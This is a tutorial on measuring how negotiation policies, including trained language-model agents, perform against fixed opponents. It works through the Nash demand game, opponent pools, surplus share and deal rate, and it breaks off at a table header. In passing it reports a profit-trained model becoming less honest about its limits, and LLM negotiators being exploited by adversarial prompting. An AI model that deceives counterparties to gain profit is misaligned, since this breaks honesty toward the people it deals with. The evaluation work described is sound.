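# Measuring whether a trained negotiation policy is exploited, safe or cooperative: payoff, exploitation, safety and regret against fixed opponents

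## The test situation and a small bargaining game

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict try to agree on terms that each prefers to no agreement. Economists have studied negotiation formally since the mid-twentieth century, and computer scientists have built programs that negotiate with one another for more than twenty years. The early programs exchanged structured offers without any language. Today the program is usually a large language model that negotiates in ordinary sentences on behalf of a buyer, a seller or a job applicant.

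A *negotiation policy* is the rule that determines what such an agent offers or replies next, or the probability of each possible move, given everything the two sides have offered and written so far. A policy can be a single line, such as "demand half, whatever happens", or a language model with billions of parameters. To judge a policy, researchers let it bargain many times with a *fixed opponent*, whose own policy they freeze for the whole test. The opponent can still react to the moves it sees, but it does not learn from them.

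We can compute from the results how much the policy earned, how much its opponents gained at its expense, and how much a better policy would have earned. The same policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and a very small game is enough to show this.

### How a model learns to negotiate

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers against frozen buyer models. The two sides alternate for up to 24 turns over a contract with seven to ten terms. Each turn is two or three sentences of prose followed by a machine-readable action, either a counter-offer or an acceptance. In one used-car sale, the buyer refused $42,500 and held at $40,000. The seller offered to accept $40,000 if the deal also included a service plan and accessories. When the two sides agree, a program scores the contract between 0 and 1 using the seller's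 private weights for each term. The seller loses 0.3 if they fail to agree, and smaller amounts for garbled turns and for prolonging the negotiation.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model bargains and receives a score like that, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Many projects first train the model by imitation. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, did both. They had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with itself, split the transcripts into single turns, and trained two smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce each turn from what came before it. Then they used reinforcement learning to train the smaller models against GPT-4.1, which stayed frozen. The trainee played each scenario eight times, and training compared each attempt's score with the average of those eight. They froze the opponent partly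 to give the trainee a steady target, and partly because two models that adapt to each other can drift into degenerate play.

Imitation raised the 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the available gain against GPT-4.1 from 22.4% to 40.8%, but the trained models closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the deal rate back up but cut the buyer's share to 20.4%, slightly below where it began. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which gave zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a loss, so closing a deal never scored worse than walking away.

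Imitation can also make a model more likely to give away too much. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a game in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. The untrained model gave away too much in 17.3% of games, compared with 29.4% after imitation alone and 13.6% after reinforcement learning. The effect of imitation presumably depends a lot on whose transcripts the model copies. The name of the training method is therefore a poor guide to how the finished policy behaves, and one has to test the policy itself.

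### Why people ask whether opponents take advantage of it

The plainest reason to test a negotiating agent is that the people it loses money for may not notice. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let AI agents trade the real belongings of 69 employees. In two of four parallel runs, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5 as an agent. The same broken folding bike, with the same owner and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so asking clients is not an adequate test of their agents.

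Other failures are cruder. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and real estate. Some buyers exceeded the budget in their instructions or paid more than the retail price. Some sellers went below wholesale cost, and some pairs kept haggling without progress until time ran out. Hua and colleagues blame part of the problem on the habits that make a chatbot pleasant. Their untrained buyer had a private target of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209, so it could not raise its offer without missing the target, and it ended up paying $275. People can also cause such failures deliberately. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that persistence and adversarial prompting work well against language models.

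An agent that concedes quickly does not necessarily close more deals. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer that conceded fastest, and it captured the smallest share of the gains (24.3%) and closed the fewest deals (86.4%).

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model solely on its own bargaining profit. The model became a stronger negotiator but less honest about its limits. When they trained buyer and seller together, the two settled into aggressive play that favoured the seller and earned less in total than the untrained models had. A high payoff can therefore come with unwanted behaviour, so an evaluator also needs to check how the other party fares.

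### Why bargaining is not like chess or poker

Much of the theory of playing well against an opponent comes from studying games like chess and two-player poker. These games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one side wins exactly what the other loses.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues give a counterexample. A buyer wants a kilogram of rice and can get it on the open market for $2.00. A seller has a kilogram and can sell it on the open market for $1.00. These alternatives are their *outside options*, what each party gets if they don't make a deal with each other. Negotiation handbooks use the term BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". At any price between $1.00 and $2.00, both do better by trading with each other, and at $1.50 each gains 50 cents. If they can't agree on a price, the negotiation ends without a deal, which is called a *breakdown*, and they lose the dollar they could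 have shared.

The rice sale is a *mixed-motive* game, one in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Both want a sale, but they disagree about the price. Haggling over the price is zero-sum once a sale is certain, but the negotiation as a whole is not, because a failed sale can leave both sides worse off. Zhu and colleagues' description of their own price haggling as zero-sum therefore holds only when a sale is certain.

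The ideas of best reply and Nash equilibrium apply to both sorts of game. A *best reply* is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best reply to the others. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose among the three moves at random with equal odds, since neither can then gain by switching policy.

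In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. This is also the player's security value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. A poker program that earns less than the value against some opponent has a weakness, and the shortfall measures its size. Bargaining has no such benchmark, and the reason is easiest to see in a game small enough to check by hand.

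### The demand game

Two players have 10 units to divide. Each demands a whole number of units from 1 to 9 without seeing the other's choice. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it demanded, and any units left over go to neither. If they add up to more than 10, the negotiation breaks down and both get nothing, so the outside option is zero for both.

Economists call this the Nash demand game. The whole-number version comes from the SEPO study, *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026). Agents in that study play four rounds at a time, but one round is enough here.

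Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 form an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing its demand alone. If a player demanding *a* raises its demand by one unit or more, the total passes 10 and it gets zero instead of *a*. If it lowers its demand, it gets less than *a*. The same holds for the other player, who demands 10 − *a*. There are nine such pairs, from (1, 9) through (5, 5) to (9, 1).

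No other pair of definite demands qualifies. When the total is below 10, either player could ask for one more unit and get it. When the total is above 10, both players get nothing, and either could instead demand what the other has left unclaimed, which is at least 1 because nobody may demand all 10.

There are more equilibria when players randomize their demands. Suppose each side demands 4 two times out of three and 6 the rest of the time. A demand of 4 always succeeds and earns 4. A demand of 6 succeeds only when the other side demands 4, so it also earns 4 on average (6 × 2/3). A demand of 5 succeeds only against a 4 and earns 3.33 on average, a demand below 4 earns less than 4, and a demand above 6 never succeeds. Neither player can improve on 4, so this is an equilibrium, although one negotiation in nine breaks down because both sides demand 6.

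A player's equilibrium payoff in this game can thus be anything from 1 to 9 units. A policy that earns 3 units matches its payoff in the (3, 7) equilibrium but falls 2 units short of its payoff in the (5, 5) equilibrium. The rules of the game don't determine which of the two is the right baseline.

The best-known method for choosing a division is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. Here that gives 5 each, because 5 × 5 = 25 is more than 4 × 6 = 24. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use it as a reference point in their experiments, where it puts the price of the rice at $1.50, but they note that it describes a cooperative ideal and not the equilibrium of the game their agents play. It is a reasonable standard of fairness, but holding out for 5 is a bad strategy against an opponent that will not take less than 8.

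### Four opponents, three policies

Four fixed opponents will do for testing. Each makes the same demand every time:

- the soft opponent demands 2;
- the fair opponent demands 5;
- the selfish opponent demands 7;
- the hard opponent demands 8.

Arumugam and colleagues use the demands of 5, 7 and 8 in their test. The soft opponent is added here so that the example includes an opponent who is easy to exploit.

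We judge three policies against these opponents. The *accommodating* policy knows what the opponent will demand and asks for the rest. If the opponent never changes its demand, a policy could learn the same thing from one earlier round. The *even-split* policy always demands 5. The *hardline* policy always demands 8.

In each cell of the table the policy's payoff comes first and the opponent's second.

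| Policy | Soft (2) | Fair (5) | Selfish (7) | Hard (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 8 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 7 | 2 / 8 |
| Even-split | 5 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Hardline | 8 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The accommodating policy makes the best reply to every opponent in the table, and its negotiations never break down. It is also the only one of the three policies against which the selfish and hard opponents earn anything. It therefore ranks best here if the aim is to maximize the client's income, but worst if the aim is to avoid rewarding bullies. Its name is a little misleading, since it takes 8 of the 10 units against the soft opponent, just as the hardline policy does.

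Even-split gives the selfish and hard opponents nothing, but its negotiations with both break down. Against the soft opponent, it leaves 3 units that neither side gets. The hardline policy does well against the soft opponent, but its negotiations with every other opponent break down, including those with the hard opponent, which plays the same way.

All of this depends on the outside option being zero. If the policy's client had a standing offer worth 3 units elsewhere, a breakdown would be better than accepting 2 from the hard opponent.

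### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

None of the four opponents responds to anything. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, call such a policy stationary, meaning that it draws its action from the same distribution every round regardless of history. A fixed opponent can also be non-stationary, and the standard example comes from another game.

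In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so in a single round mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In the *iterated* version, the same two players meet for several rounds and can see what happened in earlier ones.

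*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. It is a fixed opponent because its rule never changes, even though it responds to defection with defection and cooperates again after the other player does. Over eight rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates collects 24 points. A player who always defects collects 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other seven, for a total of 12. The best reply is to cooperate for seven rounds and defect in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond, which earns 26.

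Tit-for-tat scores 24 points against the steady cooperator, 7 against the steady defector and 21 against the player who defects at the end. It never finishes ahead of its opponent, because it defects only after its opponent has.

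## Choosing the fixed opponents

A policy can do well against tit-for-tat and badly against an opponent that always demands 8, or the reverse. The choice of fixed opponents therefore determines which faults the test can detect.

### What fixing the opponent gains and costs

If the opponent's policy is fixed, a difference in payoff between two negotiators comes from the negotiators, apart from luck. If a seller keeps learning while it bargains with two buyers in turn, the second may pay less only because the seller has learned to concede more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) script their opponents in *TERMS-Bench* for this reason, and object that a language model in that role is a black box.

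In *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) set three requirements for an opponent. It should follow a simple rule, so that the result depends mostly on the agent under test. It should keep negotiating long enough for that agent to show how it bargains, which rules out an opponent that accepts the first offer. It should also be deterministic, because random moves add noise.

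A result against fixed opponents holds only for those opponents. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. Its score was its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, with zero for no deal and −1 for offering more than its budget. The same trained buyer averaged 0.77 against the ordinary seller, 0.41 against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training, and 0.12 against a seller instructed to refuse nearly all offers. GPT-5.4 as the buyer scored 0.40, 0.18 and about zero against the same three sellers. The trained buyer therefore scored higher against every seller, although both buyers' scores varied widely from one seller to another.

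Even a large pool of fixed opponents can miss ways to exploit a policy. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs from tournaments of the early 2000s, which play rock-paper-scissors 1,000 times in a row. They recorded each program's worst loss to any of the 43, which averaged 316 points. When they trained learning algorithms specifically to beat each program, the average rose to 420, so the pool had revealed only about three quarters of the loss that trained opponents could inflict. Rock-paper-scissors has just three moves and the programs in the pool were written to win, so a pool of two or three bargaining scripts probably misses more.

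### Constant demands and gradual concessions

Opponents that always make the same demand are the easiest to interpret. A soft one shows whether a policy takes as much as it could get. Even-split, for example, takes 5 units and forgoes another 3. A fair one shows whether the policy can close a reasonable deal without demanding too much, and a hard one shows whether it gives in or walks away.

Baarslag and colleagues classified negotiating agents by testing them against just two opponents, a hardliner that never moves from the offer best for itself and a conceder that lowers its demands steadily until the deadline. They measured how far each agent moved from its own ideal contract towards its opponent's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). This *concession rate* depends on the agent's offers, not on whether the two sides agree, so a negotiation that breaks down still yields a measurement.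 The agents, which included seven entrants from a 2010 tournament of negotiating programs, fell into four types.

| Type | Example | Concession to the conceder | Concession to the hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceder | Steady conceder | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Matcher | Tit-for-tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Inverter | Yushu (tournament entrant) | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Competitor | Agent K (tournament winner) | 0.12 | 0.18 |

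Yushu and Agent K look almost identical when the conceder is the only opponent. Adding the hardliner shows the difference, because Yushu gives it nearly everything and Agent K doesn't. The policies from the demand game can be classified the same way. The accommodating policy is an inverter, because it takes 8 units from the soft opponent and yields 8 to the hard one. The even-split policy is a matcher, and the hardline policy is a competitor.

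The timing of concessions matters too. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, defined a family of scripts that begin with an ambitious offer and reach their limit exactly at the deadline. In its simplest form, the share of the total concession that a script has made by time *t*, with a deadline at *T*, is (*t*/*T*)^(1/β). A β above 1 gives an early conceder. A β below 1 gives a *Boulware* script, which hardly moves until the end. (The name comes from Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and sticking to it.)

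For example, the two sides of the demand game might exchange offers until a deadline, with the opponent lowering its demand from 9 units to 3.

| Share of time used | Boulware (β = 0.2) | Steady (β = 1) | Early conceder (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A patient policy that accepts at the last moment gets 7 units from all three opponents. An impatient policy that always accepts halfway through gets 5.2 from the early conceder and 1.2 from the Boulware script, so the Boulware script is the best of the three for detecting impatience. It also detects a policy that treats its slow early concessions as a final offer and ends the negotiation.

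### Scripts that react

None of these scripts changes its strategy in response to what the policy does, so the test cannot show whether an adaptive opponent would retaliate against extreme demands or reciprocate generous offers.

Faratin and colleagues also described imitative scripts, intended to protect an agent from exploitation. In the proportional version, if a buyer raises its bid from $40 to $44, the seller multiplies its own price by 40/44, which takes it from $100 to about $91. If the buyer stops raising its bid, the seller stops lowering its price. A policy that waits for the other side to concede, which worked well against the Boulware script, therefore wins no concessions from this one.

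An imitator can also expose a policy that looks perfect against constant demands. Let the demand game run for four rounds against a copycat that opens with 5 and then repeats the policy's previous demand. Even-split earns 5 each time, for a total of 20, which is the most that any policy can earn here. Hardline earns nothing. Now take a version of the accommodating policy that has to learn what its opponent wants, so it demands 10 minus the opponent's last demand. If it opens cautiously with 2, the rounds go as follows:

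| Round | Policy demands | Copycat demands | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The policy earns 7 of the 20 available units because each side keeps responding to a demand that the other has already dropped. If it had opened with 5, it would have earned all 20. Against constant opponents, the policy loses at most one round's payoff because of its opening.

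### Frozen language models

A frozen language model can plead, threaten and lie, unlike a script that exchanges only numbers, so it is the natural opponent for testing whether words alone change a policy's behavior. Liu and colleagues used instructions to give their seller several personas. GPT-5.4, as the buyer, usually scored 0.40. It scored 0.38 when the seller begged for a higher price and 0.13 when the seller used insults and threats. The lower score could mean that GPT-5.4 gives in to bullying, but a seller instructed to be aggressive may also hold out for higher prices. Separating the two explanations would take a seller that makes the same offers in different words.

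A language model also makes mistakes, and a policy in training can learn to exploit them. Liu and colleagues therefore had a program intercept any turn in which the seller went below its own cost. Without that check, the buyer might have scored well only by confusing the seller. Because the model's replies also vary from run to run, Liu and colleagues repeated each of their 128 test products four times. A commercial model stays fixed only while its provider keeps that version available, whereas anyone can rerun a ten-line script years later.

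### The SEPO study's models and games

The SEPO study uses scripts throughout. Arumugam and colleagues trained two small open models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-4B, in two stages. In the first stage, the models imitated about 32,000 examples of play by simple scripts. Each example contained the history of the game, a short piece of reasoning that a program filled in from a template, and a move. In the simpler of the two negotiation games, 32% of the demonstrations came from a script that splits evenly, 27% from one labelled "balanced", 18% from a conceder, 15% from tit-for-tat and 8% from random play.

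The second stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was the model's payoff minus penalties for exploitation, collusion and harm to outsiders. The researchers then compared the original model, the model after imitation and the model after both stages, using 20 episodes against each opponent.

Three of their five games are not negotiations:

- the iterated prisoner's dilemma, over eight rounds;
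- a six-round auction in which each bidder values the item at 2 or 4 and submits a sealed bid of 1, 2 or 3;
- Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game for two players with a three-card deck, in episodes of six hands.

Negotiation v1 is the demand game over four rounds, and neither side has private information. In negotiation v2, the two sides divide books, hats and balls, with between one and four of each. Each side has its own private values for the three types. Both name the quantities they want, and they get them if the stock covers both requests for every type. Otherwise both get nothing. A player who gets two books it values at 3 each and one hat it values at 1 earns 7. Unlike v1, this game allows trades that benefit both sides, since one may value mostly books and the other mostly hats.

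The study's main negotiation results pair Qwen with v1 and Gemma with v2. Gemma could work out from the v1 prompt that it should demand 10 minus the opponent's last demand, so it already played well before training and had little room to improve. Qwen had trouble with v2's answer format. It tended to write a possible demand in the middle of a long passage of reasoning, where the program that reads the moves could mistake it for the final answer. Because the two results come from different games with different opponents, we cannot use them to judge which model negotiates better.

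Gemma worked out the rule that earned 7 out of 20 against the copycat. Arumugam and colleagues describe it as the dominant counter-strategy in v1. It does well against the constant demands that make up most of the v1 pools, which contain no imitator. The v2 training pool includes one.

### Three pools and a broken rule

Each game has up to three pools of opponents. The payoff comes from play against the *training pool*. The exploitation penalty comes from play against the *exploit pool*, which contains aggressive opponents. The *collusive pool* contains cooperative partners and tests whether the model coordinates with them in harmful ways. In the table below, italics mark opponents that appear in more than one pool of the same game.

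| Game | Training pool | Exploit pool | Collusive pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, mixed, grim trigger | Always defect, alternating defector | Always cooperate |
| Auction | Truthful, conservative, shaded, adaptive | Aggressive | Collusive low bidder |
| Negotiation v1 | *Demand 5*, demand 6, conceder, *demand 8* | Demand 7, *demand 8* | *Demand 5* |
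| Negotiation v2 | *Fair*, tit-for-tat, conceder | Greedy, hardball | *Fair* |
| Kuhn poker | *Near-equilibrium*, tight, loose | *Near-equilibrium*, always bet | None |

(Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for good. The greedy negotiator demands every item, and the hardball one demands all of the two types it values most.)

Arumugam and colleagues state that each strategy belongs to exactly one pool. They call a breach of this rule an implementation bug, because the model would receive conflicting signals about the same action. But their own list of pools breaks the rule in three of the five games, so either the list does not match the experiments or the experiments had the bug.

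The demand-8 opponent in v1 creates a conflict because it belongs to both the training pool and the exploit pool. If the model demands 2 against it, the model earns 2 units and the opponent earns 8. That is the model's best demand in training, since anything higher earns zero, but no demand is worse in the exploit pool, since the opponent gets its 8 units only when the model demands 2 or less. The overlap affects testing as well as training, because learning to yield to a demand of 8 raises both the model's payoff and its measured exploitation.

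The overlap between the training and collusive pools is harder to interpret, because it is not obvious what colluding with a fair opponent would mean here. We presumably want a negotiator to split evenly with such an opponent, and the demand game has no third party for the two to cheat.

In Kuhn poker, the overlap only gives the near-equilibrium player more weight, which does little harm. The game is zero-sum, so earning more from that player is the same as losing less to it, and the two signals agree.

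Scores from studies that use different opponents are hard to compare, even when the formula is identical, because a score against one set of opponents is weak evidence of how the model would do against another. For negotiation, *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a search algorithm, a player that moves at random and other language models as opponents. The SEPO study by Arumugam and colleagues uses five scripts for v2. Arumugam and colleagues nevertheless describe their relative score, NRA, as directly comparable with the scores published in *GTBENCH*, on the grounds that both studies use the same opponent pools.

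### Averages and near-copies

To combine results from several opponents, Arumugam and colleagues compute exploitation for each one separately and then average these values, so that each opponent counts equally. This can give a different result from averaging over all rounds if the policy plays some opponents more than others. Suppose the hardline policy plays 30 rounds against the soft opponent, earning 8 each time, and 10 rounds against the hard opponent, earning nothing. Its average payoff is 6 over all rounds, but 4 when averaged per opponent first.

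The researchers' stated reason for averaging per opponent is that pooling all results lets a strong result against one opponent hide a weak result against another. Averaging per opponent doesn't fully prevent that, because a mean of 3 can come from two opponents that each gain 3, or from one that gains 6 and one that gains nothing. When every opponent plays the same number of games, as in the study's own tests, both methods give the same answer. A report should therefore include the separate result for each opponent, so that readers can see any weakness.

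If every opponent has equal weight, the result depends on how many similar opponents are in the set. Against the soft, fair, selfish and hard opponents, even-split earns 5, 5, 0 and 0, for a mean of 2.5, and hardline earns 8, 0, 0 and 0, for a mean of 2. Adding a fifth opponent that demands 1, which is nearly a copy of the soft one, raises even-split's mean to 3.0 and hardline's to 3.2. The ranking reverses although neither policy has changed.

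The exploit pool for v1 has a milder case of this. Its two members demand 7 and 8. A policy that always demands 4 or more gives neither of them anything, and one that always demands 2 or less gives in to both. Among constant demands, only 3 tells them apart, so the two members are nearly redundant.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) illustrates the general problem with three agents that beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. A plain average correctly rates all three as equal, but adding a second copy of one agent makes the agent that beats it appear to be the best. The paper's remedy, *Nash averaging*, weights agents by their equilibrium probabilities in a game where each player picks an agent to play for it. Identical agents then share a single weight. The method assumes zero-sum scores, which bargaining doesn't have. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) guarantees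 that copies don't affect the ratings in games that are not zero-sum, which earlier extensions of Nash averaging did not.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that a method that ignores copies cannot give an important task more weight. If four out of five people who bargain with a client really are soft, a pool with the same proportion gives the right estimate of the client's income. For a handful of scripts, it seems simplest to average within each kind of opponent, then choose and report a weight for each kind. In the example with five opponents, even-split then scores higher again (2.5 to 2).

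### A minimum set

Five kinds of opponent cover most of the weaknesses described above, and four of them take a few lines of code each. The demands given here apply to the demand game.

- **Soft (demands 2).** Finds a policy that leaves units unclaimed, and shows how much it takes from someone who doesn't resist.
- **Fair (demands 5).** Finds a policy that overreaches and loses a deal that was there for the taking.
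- **Hard (demands 8).** Shows whether the policy yields or accepts a breakdown. Where the sides exchange offers over time, a Boulware script belongs here too.
- **Reactive (copies the last demand).** Finds a policy that cannot settle into a stable agreement, or whose greed provokes retaliation.
- **Held-out.** An opponent that played no part in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep.

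The held-out opponent should differ in kind from the others. An opponent that demands 7 is hardly a new test for a policy trained against one that demands 8. What a learner picks up about some opponents partly carries over to others. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on games between 30 of their programs. It correctly predicted 69% of those programs' moves and 56% of the moves in games between programs it had never seen, compared with 33% for guessing.

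Bergemann and colleagues trained their models against GPT-4.1 and held out another OpenAI model, o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, their smaller buyer captured 11.6% of the available gain from o3-mini, little more than half its share against GPT-4.1. Before training, the same model had captured 11.2% from o3-mini, also half its share against GPT-4.1, so o3-mini was the tougher opponent from the start. Without that baseline, the gap after training would suggest that the policy only works on the opponent it trained with, so the original model has to face the held-out opponent as well. Testing against o3-mini also showed a possible fault that had not appeared against GPT-4.1. In 400 scenarios where no deal could benefit both sides, the untrained seller agreed to a price below its own minimum 16 times against each opponent. After training, it did so 16 times against GPT-4.1 and 26 times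 against o3-mini.

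## Measuring payoff, alone and relative to the opponent

### Mean payoff and its scale

A policy's *mean payoff* is its total earnings divided by the number of rounds it played. In the demand game, the accommodating policy earns 8, 5, 3 and 2 units against the soft, fair, selfish and hard opponents, an average of 4.5 per round. The even-split policy averages 2.5 and the hardline policy averages 2.0.

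We can also divide the total payoff by the number of episodes. If every episode has four rounds, as in the SEPO study, the accommodating policy earns 18 per episode and the ranking stays the same. If episodes vary in length, the ranking can change. A seller that gains $60 in two turns earns more per turn than one that gains $80 in four, but it earns its client $20 less. When an episode ends in a single contract, payoff per episode is the measure to report.

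Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number never changes which policy ranks first, but scale matters when we average over games or items of different sizes. Suppose a buyer can gain at most $10 on a lamp and at most $1,000 on a car. Buyer A gains $8 and $400, and buyer B gains $2 and $500. B has the higher average in dollars ($251 to $204), but A has the higher average share of the possible gain (60% to 35%). A client who wants both items should hire B. A researcher who wants to know how well the two bargain in general might prefer the shares, because the dollar average depends almost entirely on the car.

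Arumugam and colleagues rescale payoffs during training so that a penalty of a given size carries similar weight in each of their five games. They say the scale makes mutual cooperation worth 3, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, but their formula multiplies payoffs by 3 and divides by the game's maximum payoff. Taken literally, the formula makes mutual cooperation worth 1.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the maximum is 5. An even split in the demand game would be worth 3 according to the description but about 1.7 according to the formula. The payoffs in their results appear to be unscaled, since one of them is 10.93.

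### Outside options and the available surplus

A payoff of 33 points is a loss for someone who would have had 42 without the deal. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of one model represented three groups and voted on a single offer. In one game, the groups would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed, and the proposer offered 77, 33 and 71. The second group's representative voted no, which was enough to block the offer. The offer would have raised the combined payoff from 125 points to 181, but that total doesn't show that the second group would have lost nine points.

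Subtracting the outside option from the payoff reveals such losses. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference a party's *surplus*. In its experiments, language models and business students negotiated cases adapted from MBA courses, in which each side has a private outside option.

In the demand game, the outside option has been zero so far. If the policy's client has a standing offer worth 3 units elsewhere, every breakdown yields 3:

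| Policy | Mean payoff, outside option 0 | Mean payoff, outside option 3 | Mean surplus over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Even-split | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Hardline | 2.0 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

The hardline policy now ranks above even-split because it has three breakdowns and even-split has two. The accommodating policy still ranks first, though it would average 4.75 if it walked away from the hard opponent. If the client has an alternative, scoring every breakdown as zero will rank stubborn policies too low.

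Surplus still depends on the size of the deal, so many studies divide it by the most that the two sides could have gained together. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, a buyer will pay up to $1,200 for a used laptop and the seller will accept $900 or more, so the available surplus is $300. If they agree on $1,050, each has a *surplus share* of one half. In general, if the buyer's limit is *b*, the seller's limit is *s* and the price is *p*, the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*).

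In a sale where only the price is open, any price between the limits divides the same total. In other negotiations the two sides can leave part of the surplus unclaimed, so a side's share depends on whether we divide by the surplus they obtained or the surplus that was available. In its deal with the soft opponent, Even-split gets 5 units and the opponent gets 2. Even-split's share is 71% of the 7 units they obtained, but 50% of the 10 available.

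*PieArena* reports pie share and efficiency separately. A party's *pie share* is its fraction of the surplus that the two sides obtained, and *efficiency* is that surplus divided by the largest possible one. In a job negotiation with several terms, 23 pairs of students reached an average efficiency of 87%. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75%. Pie shares cannot show this difference, because the shares of two copies of the same model always average one half. The *PieArena* leaderboard, which ranks models by play against one another, uses only pie shares, so a model can lead it by taking most of a small surplus.

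### Deal rate and value per deal

A low mean payoff can come from too few deals or from bad ones. Let *q* be the proportion of negotiations that end in a deal, and *v* the mean payoff in those that do. With an outside option of zero, breakdowns add nothing to the total, so

mean payoff = *q* × *v* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q* × *v*.

If the outside option is worth *d*, each breakdown yields *d*, so the mean payoff becomes *d* + *q* × (*v* − *d*). For the hardline policy with an outside option of 3, that is 3 + 0.25 × (8 − 3) = 4.25, as in the table above.

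The next table goes back to an outside option of zero and adds a *timid* policy, which demands 2 whatever the opponent does.

| Policy | Deal rate | Value per deal | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 100% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Even-split | 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Hardline | 25% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Timid | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The timid and hardline policies have the same mean payoff. The timid policy reaches a deal with every opponent but gets little from each, while the hardline policy gets a lot from the soft opponent and nothing from the others. To improve, the timid policy has to ask for more and the hardline policy for less, but a developer can't tell which change a policy needs from its mean payoff alone.

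Value per deal is just as misleading on its own. It is highest for the hardline policy because the average leaves out the three opponents with whom that policy reached no deal. Any policy can raise its value per deal by refusing its worst deals, even if they are better than no deal.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reported each model's average score both over all dialogues and over only those that ended in agreement. Its goal-seeking models outperformed models that only imitated people, but they failed more often to reach a deal with a human partner, largely because they bargained more aggressively.

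Today's strongest language models close nearly every possible deal and differ mostly in how much of the available surplus they capture, so ranking them by deal rate would hide the difference. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern among the leaders of 13 models they ran through the same 1,800 price negotiations against scripted opponents.

A policy can get better terms without giving up deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 as a seller opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other four models, and then conceded faster than they did. It had both the largest share per deal (77.0%) and the highest deal rate (95.6%) of the five sellers.

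### Imitation and reinforcement learning in bilateral trade

In the training experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, the two factors moved in opposite directions. The researchers tested both of their Qwen3 models before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Each test against GPT-4.1 included 400 scenarios in which some price would benefit both sides. The table gives the results for these scenarios, with the three stages in order. The last column is the product of the other two.

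| Model and role | Deal rate (%) | Share per deal (%) | Share overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
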